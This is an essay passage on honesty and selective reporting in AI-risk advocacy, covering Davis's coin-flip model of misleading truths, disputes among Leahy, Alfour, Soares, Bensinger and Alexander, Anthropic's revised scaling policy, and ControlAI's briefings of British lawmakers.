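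He calculates how much selective reporting can mislead in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and each of those halves the odds, bringing them to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

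This is selective reporting. Her words are the same in both cases, and what you should conclude depends on how she chose them. She can't fool you if you know how she chose, but if you wrongly trust her to be impartial, she can make you believe almost anything, given enough flips. The economist Benjamin Enke suggests in *What you see* that people may never ask themselves what evidence they are missing.

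Davis also considers communities whose members select facts to stay within the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in public at a given time without losing respectability. In his model, the people in a town can safely mention only one fact that favours the other side for every three that favour their own. Nine facts bear on a decision, three for each side and three neutral. He scores the public discussion by how many facts come up and how evenly. A perfect discussion scores 3.17, and partisans who suppress every awkward fact score 2.58. The townspeople, who are truthful but cautious, score 3.03, which is surprisingly good.

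They do so well because they don't all mention the same awkward fact. If they did, the same formula would give 2.81. In AI policy, the people keeping quiet may all be leaving out how likely they think a catastrophe is, so nobody else provides that information.

Davis's partial remedy is to tell people how you are choosing what to report, and he admits he has no better theory of honesty. Deep honesty, which three anonymous writers proposed in 2024, goes further. It asks you to explain what you actually believe and let the listener decide what to do about it, instead of choosing the true statements that will get the result you want. The writers' main argument is that you have blind spots. If you pick the message that seems likely to work best, you will tend to pick one whose effects you have overestimated, whereas a listener who knows what you really think may see something you missed.

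Deep honesty doesn't require you to tell everyone everything. You can avoid a subject if you are open about doing so, and the writers think full candour is sometimes too risky. They withheld their own names and explained why in a footnote.

### Backing the second-best policy

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both worked at the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They had talked to many people who privately thought that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, ought to stop. These people thought a halt was infeasible, so they campaigned for something milder and kept their full view quiet, taking care not to say anything false. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour argued that concealing what you think is lying if you can foresee that it will mislead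 people, whatever your intentions. They added that people who felt constrained by the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public, were themselves helping to set its limits.

Their newest example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company says in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would require which safeguards. Anthropic had published the first one a month earlier, committing to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Leahy and Alfour complained that safety people endorsed these policies far more loudly than they admitted to wanting a halt. As a result, the two men kept hearing that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue AI development.

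In the top reply on the EA Forum, a commenter agreed that hiding your beliefs like this is misleading, but objected that people don't generally call it a lie. The paint-shop experiments mostly support him, although Bob only stayed silent, while Leahy and Alfour were also complaining about what people chose to say loudly. His second objection is more important. He wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, unless they are dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20.

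That "unless" is a large concession, because Leahy and Alfour were accusing people of hiding the $20. Alfour later explained that he counts as a lie anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By that test, the campaigner for $15 is lying if his audience will predictably take $15 for his ideal, but not if they know what he really wants. Alfour also allowed that some lies are justified, including lies to a murderer at the door and many lies about one's private life. He therefore means something broader and milder by "lie" than the word suggests, though he wants very high standards when the subject is human extinction.

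One reader mocked him by demanding that everybody list their five most controversial political opinions, on the grounds that lies of omission are lies too. The joke doesn't quite work, because someone who openly declines to answer doesn't necessarily leave anyone with a false belief. Another reader asked who has to be able to predict the false belief, which is a better objection because a campaigner often can't tell what each listener will infer.

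Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU have started to require leading developers to publish one. But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had sometimes been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. It now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

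The pledge had never been absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Williams and Freund say that the company nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding, and failed to correct it. A promise with a footnote isn't a lie under the literal-truth code, but it is under Alfour's definition if Anthropic could foresee how people would read it. Williams and Freund still think it better to be honest about the constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company wouldn't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word.

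All this partly supports Leahy and Alfour's view that the policies made it look acceptable to carry on, but it doesn't show that anyone who endorsed them in 2023 was hiding a belief. Anthropic has also since slowed down, though no pledge required it to. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company announced the delay in November 2026 and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it.

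### The adviser and the legislator

Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, mostly because he expects people to lose control of the technology. He meets a legislator and talks only about how AI could help terrorists make bioweapons, and he believes everything he says.

The literal-truth code allows this. If she asks whether bioweapons are his biggest worry, he can't say yes, but he can decline to answer and hope she doesn't draw the obvious conclusion.

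Meta-honesty also requires him to be as honest as an unusually honest person, and such people disagree about whether he should bring up the 30% unprompted. The code is clearer about what he must do if she asks whether he would keep quiet about a bigger fear to hold her attention. He has to tell her that he would, but few legislators will think to ask.

On Davis's account, the harm depends on what she assumes about advisers. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that this adviser fears a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that an adviser who did would mention it. His silence then lowers her estimate that he is worried to about 9%. If she instead knows that advisers never raise such fears in a first meeting, she learns nothing from his silence and stays at 50%.

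To be deeply honest, he would consider what she would most want to know, which is probably the 30%. He could still talk only about bioweapons if he told her that they aren't his biggest worry and that he would rather talk about his other worries another time.

Leahy and Alfour would call him a liar if she predictably comes away believing that bioweapons are his main concern. The commenter who wrote about the minimum wage would not, provided he is open about the 30% elsewhere, such as in published articles. Alfour's definition is stricter, because a legislator who hasn't read the articles ends up with the same false belief.

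Whether he lied to her also depends a lot on what she asked him for. If she wanted a briefing on bioweapons, he has given her one. If she asked him to explain the dangers of AI and he agreed, he is in the same position as Bob after promising to keep an eye on the paint, and most people would probably say he had lied to her.

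## Should people who fear an AI catastrophe say so plainly in public?

Some real people, like the adviser who talks about bioweapons, fear something worse than the danger they name. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

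Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the main danger is. You can do this politely, for example by telling a senator that he needn't agree with you and that you would be glad to work together on other things in the meantime. The same sentence can be courageous from one person and cowardly from another, depending on whether it matches what the speaker believes. Soares would call a warning about terrorists making bioweapons cowardly only if the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. He also objects when people who believe the risk is substantial say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention.

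### Five endorsements out of seven

People had told Soares for years that he was an idealist trying to get out of a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. His new evidence against this view was the advance praise for the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which is as blunt as its title. They approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time.

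This is weak evidence. The authors chose whom to ask, and even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. More importantly, nobody sent a softer book to another seven people, so the praise can't show that bluntness did better than caution. Soares acknowledges that few celebrities replied to cold emails, that most people working in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

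One reply in the book's defense was that the endorsements would be surprising even if they were the best available, because endorsers like these usually can't be found at all. That's a fair point against anyone who thought no respectable official would engage with the subject, but it doesn't show what a lobbyist should say to the next official.

Soares and a friend had already disagreed about a harder case. The friend helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed, while Soares concluded that the message had been too mild to get through.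 He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who worried about falling behind China, and J.D. Vance, who thought regulation would protect the established companies, both of whom talked as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares asked why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual paperwork.

He admits that the veto could not settle the argument, because both of them could explain it. Under the odds rule, the veto was about equally likely on either theory. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

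Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger SB 1047, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more good for the public conversation. The disagreement is therefore partly about aims, because a drafter who wants a law this year and a campaigner who wants the country to understand the danger can prefer different bills even if they agree on every forecast.

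Shlegeris also thought it was a mistake to talk as if your beliefs were obvious when your audience finds them contentious. Listeners may wonder whether you think they are idiots or whether you are an ideologue, and it is harder for them to say "that's not obvious, why do you think that?" He tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept. For example, the claim that an AI might want to take our stuff is harder to accept than the claim that AI is a huge deal.

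Soares agreed that nobody should pretend. He said he was mainly thinking of people who get so caught up in whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget to mention what they are sure of, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. But for some people, speaking plainly means including qualifications. One commenter, who leans towards 25%, said he couldn't honestly announce that all this should stop without saying how, because some ways of stopping could make things much worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but did not get what they hoped for.

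None of this depends on Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that lies are contagious. Soares applies that argument to machines in *Truth and Advantage* (2023). Suppose engineers want an AI not to notice that the Earth is round. They can feed flat-earth rants to a weak AI, but a more capable one will compare shadows in two Egyptian cities and work out the truth. The lie is contagious because the AI uses trigonometry and its other reasoning tools for everything else, so the engineers can't remove them without crippling it. On public speech, Soares instead predicts that people respond well to candour. He also suspects that speakers mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience will react badly. This is close to Yudkowsky's warning about corrupted hardware, although the temptation here is to avoid embarrassment rather than to seize power.

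### The quarrel of April 2026

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made a charge much closer to the one in *Dark Side Epistemology*. When asked on X what effective altruists had done badly about AI, he accused Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their fears to protect their influence. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the movement's largest funder.

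Bensinger also accused them of shifting the burden of proof. He said they assume that technical safety is under control unless somebody proves the problem intractable. They also assume that governments can't coordinate on international agreements unless somebody proves they can, and both assumptions favour continuing AI development.

If that is accurate, it is the same as the dragon owner demanding evidence for everything except his dragon. But people can have good reasons for setting different standards. Bensinger himself would require engineers to show that a product is safe, as other branches of engineering do, and he would defend this by pointing to the consequences of error. The accusation therefore needs evidence that people chose the standard because of the answer it gave. He offered very little such evidence in the original post, and the 2008 essay warns against dismissing an argument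 by guessing why someone made it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the charge was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had written that he put the chance of doom at 50%. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander argued that they don't believe everything except a pause is hopeless, and that this is why they don't say it. He added that MIRI had no standing to lecture anyone about the effects of speech. By his account, it had introduced the founders of DeepMind to their investors, helped interest Sam Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and told Silicon Valley that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. He said MIRI had also warned that the technology would destroy the world, but that investors paid less attention to the warning.

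Bensinger calls this story a myth and doubts that MIRI sped up AI on balance. Shlegeris also thought Alexander was being unfair. But if the story is even partly true, it is awkward for advocates of plain speech, because MIRI was saying exactly what it believed.

Shlegeris thought both men were badly wrong about who believes what. In his view, Amodei really does put the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, below 5%, while the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy generally put it higher. He thought Amodei and the Open Philanthropy group had both been reasonably honest in public, and that parts of Bensinger's description were fair to Anthropic but not to that group. Another commenter replied that Bensinger had mainly meant Anthropic's leaders and the people now in charge of the movement's institutions.

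Amodei believes there is a 25% chance of things going really badly but a less than 5% chance of catastrophic misalignment. Alexander suggested that Amodei also fears something like a permanent dictatorship, which would make the two figures consistent, but few people who heard the first figure would guess the second. Bensinger complained that nobody outside the field knows what "really, really badly" means, and the confusion among insiders gives his complaint some support.

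He apologised for sounding harsher than he intended, for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general, and for mixing sarcastic criticism into what looked like a summary of other people's views. Alexander also withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates. Plain statements can still fail if listeners have already decided which side the speaker is on. On another occasion, Bensinger had taken the philosopher Will MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI, although MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" in the review Bensinger was answering.

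### Counting the loud statements

Bensinger then proposed a better test than collecting frightening quotations. He would average Anthropic's public statements, weighted by how prominent the company tries to make each one, and ask whether an uninformed person would learn from the result how bad the situation is. In an invented example, if a company issues one stark warning with a prominence of 5 and 20 cheerful announcements with a prominence of 10 each, the warning makes up 5/205, or about 2.4%, of what the public is meant to notice. Every statement may be sincere, but together they mislead, as did the woman who truthfully reported only the coin flips that came up heads.

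A chatbot maker would fail this test even if everything it said about risk were perfect, because any company that sells things mostly talks about them. A fairer test would average only what a company says about the future of AI, and give more weight to answers that someone is relying on. Bensinger gives examples rather than a count, but one of them would still apply under that test. Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and might be best approached through more imminent ones. Bensinger finds this indefensible from someone who expects extremely powerful AI soon.

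Amodei has since become louder. In November 2026, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and said AI companies must slow down enough to get through it safely. It proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He made these points in an essay rather than in passing in an interview, and Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). On Bensinger's test, the essay should count heavily in Amodei's favour.

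The essay is more mixed on the burden of proof. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", that pausing is infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome instead of arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks very small risks would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. Amodei's position looks like the asymmetry Bensinger described, in which safety is presumed and a halt is ruled out. But Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, so he hasn't rejected international agreement altogether. And if he really believes the risks can be made very small, he is being honest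 when he says so, even though Lifland disagrees with that belief.

The Center for AI Safety organised a different sort of criticism twelve days earlier. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's stock market launch and gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Soares signed it.

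The statement acknowledges that Anthropic gives warnings and criticizes the company for acting against them, so it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic hides its fears. It also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation Anthropic published in February. Signatures showing how many people distrust a company can't show what its leaders privately believe.

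### Can anyone predict what a careful message will do?

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (2026), David Manheim responds to Bensinger's complaint about "eleven-dimensional chess" with the Overton window by setting the morality aside and asking whether such strategizing works. To shade your message for strategic reasons, you have to predict how listeners will react, how others will react to them, and how institutions and opponents will respond to the pattern. If you had a 70% chance of getting each of four such steps right, which is an invented and generous figure, you would get all four right only 24% of the time. People overrate their skill because they remember the few strategies that seemed to work, and nobody writes about the clever framings that went unnoticed.

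Manheim's main example from AI is that effective altruists spent years talking about "global catastrophe" when they meant extinction, which he says he did himself. Then AI improved, the public suddenly became interested, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without any of the preparation that had seemed essential. Manheim accepts that most of the patient work on credibility probably helped. He also admits that stories like this one are easy to tell afterwards, which is the fault he is criticising.

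The argument also counts against bold messages. In 2020 activists adopted the slogan "Defund the police", believing that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Opponents attributed the slogan to every Democrat they could, and the association hurt the moderate reforms. According to Manheim, the slogan polled badly even among Black voters who supported the goals behind it. A reader objected that some activists sincerely wanted to defund the police, and that softer words would have misrepresented them. Their sincerity would clear them of manipulation, but it wouldn't have stopped opponents from using the slogan. Opponents could use MIRI's book title against moderate AI proposals in the same way.

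If nobody can foresee the effects of speech, Soares can't be confident that speaking courageously works either. Manheim argues that when forecasts are worthless, people should by default say what they think, because others can then respond and they can find out where they are wrong. His argument resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 point about hidden connections, but it doesn't involve any corruption of the rules of reasoning.

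Manheim says strategic communication can succeed when the audience is well defined, the chain of effects is short and feedback is quick, an exception that covers much of the present dispute. He is also unsure how far his advice applies to negotiating legislation. The drafters of SB 1047 had to persuade a known set of legislators and one governor. They may have guessed wrong, but people sometimes guess right with an audience like that.

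### A coalition that watches itself

In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raemon (2025), who helps run LessWrong, proposes a political bloc strong enough to prevent dangerous AI without ruining its members' judgement. The threat is what Raemon calls mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. Under a heading that says lying and misleadingness are contagious, Raemon cites the 2008 argument, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, and says the pressure spreads from politicians to the people raising money for them, and then to anyone who might ask awkward questions.

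Yudkowsky described one lie requiring another, but this problem spreads from person to person. It is arguably the more realistic danger for a movement, because it can start without anyone lying.

Raemon would separate the people who rally support from the watchdogs who judge candidates. The watchdogs would work as individuals, so that none of them has to protect an organisation's reputation. They would look into candidates privately during early fundraising and publish their assessments afterwards. Prediction markets would estimate whether each politician will keep their promises. Having passed a relevant bill would count for much more than saying "I believe in AI safety", which anybody can say. Raemon gave $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York politician, partly because Bores had passed such a bill.

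The plan depends on information that people will share only in confidence, and the powerful may retaliate or sue. The watchdogs would therefore begin with secrets and favours of their own, which is how a reputation alliance starts. Publishing afterwards helps, but by then donors will have spent their money.

### What happened when campaigners said "extinction"

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has run the largest practical trial of plain speech so far. It asks British lawmakers to sign a statement whose first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that all the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the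 word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

People who knew Parliament well made that prediction, and it was wrong. Their mistake is the clearest support for Soares's suspicion that insiders overestimate the downsides of speaking candidly.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, counts 125 signatories by May 2026, after 16 months' work by about three staff. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so. They compare the campaign with eight others and rate it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, against ControlAI's 94. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the Scottish,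 Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It had signed up roughly 47 MPs, or 35 a year, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the EU, got 87 in 12 months. That campaign had a sympathetic press and a popular cause, so ControlAI's record is still impressive.

García Martínez says support is spreading faster and faster. Later figures don't clearly show this, since Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 125" at the end of July. García Martínez also acknowledges that support grew partly because of the visible pace of AI and scandals over sexualised deepfakes.

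The statement is less bold than its first sentence suggests. Signatories say that experts have warned of extinction, which is true whatever the signatories themselves think, and they ask the government to deliver binding regulation it had already promised. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and García Martínez explains that the conversations moved towards one as lawmakers came to understand the issue. The campaign therefore stated the danger plainly while introducing its preferred remedy gradually. That is compatible with honesty if lawmakers could easily find out that ControlAI wanted a ban, but it is not quite the approach Soares recommended for SB 1047.

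García Martínez's own reason for honesty is trust. Lawmakers talk to each other, so if a campaigner changes the message to please one party, the other will find out. This is a good reason not to tell Labour and the Conservatives different things, but a weaker reason not to leave the same thing out when talking to both.

Signatures also don't mean a law will pass. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent superintelligence, but Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely pass. lgonza found about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI in a period when the AI industry had at least 530.

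Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of catastrophe could still divert money or regulators' attention even if it doesn't distract individuals. The experiments also compared topics; they did not compare a frank speaker with a guarded one who privately believes the same thing.

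A direct test would randomly assign lawmakers to a briefing about extinction or one about nearer dangers, then compare what they did over the following year. With 80 lawmakers in each group, about as many meetings as ControlAI has already held, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference in the share who sign only if it were roughly 22 percentage points or more. For the briefings to be honest, the organisers would need two sets of speakers, each giving the briefing they believe in.
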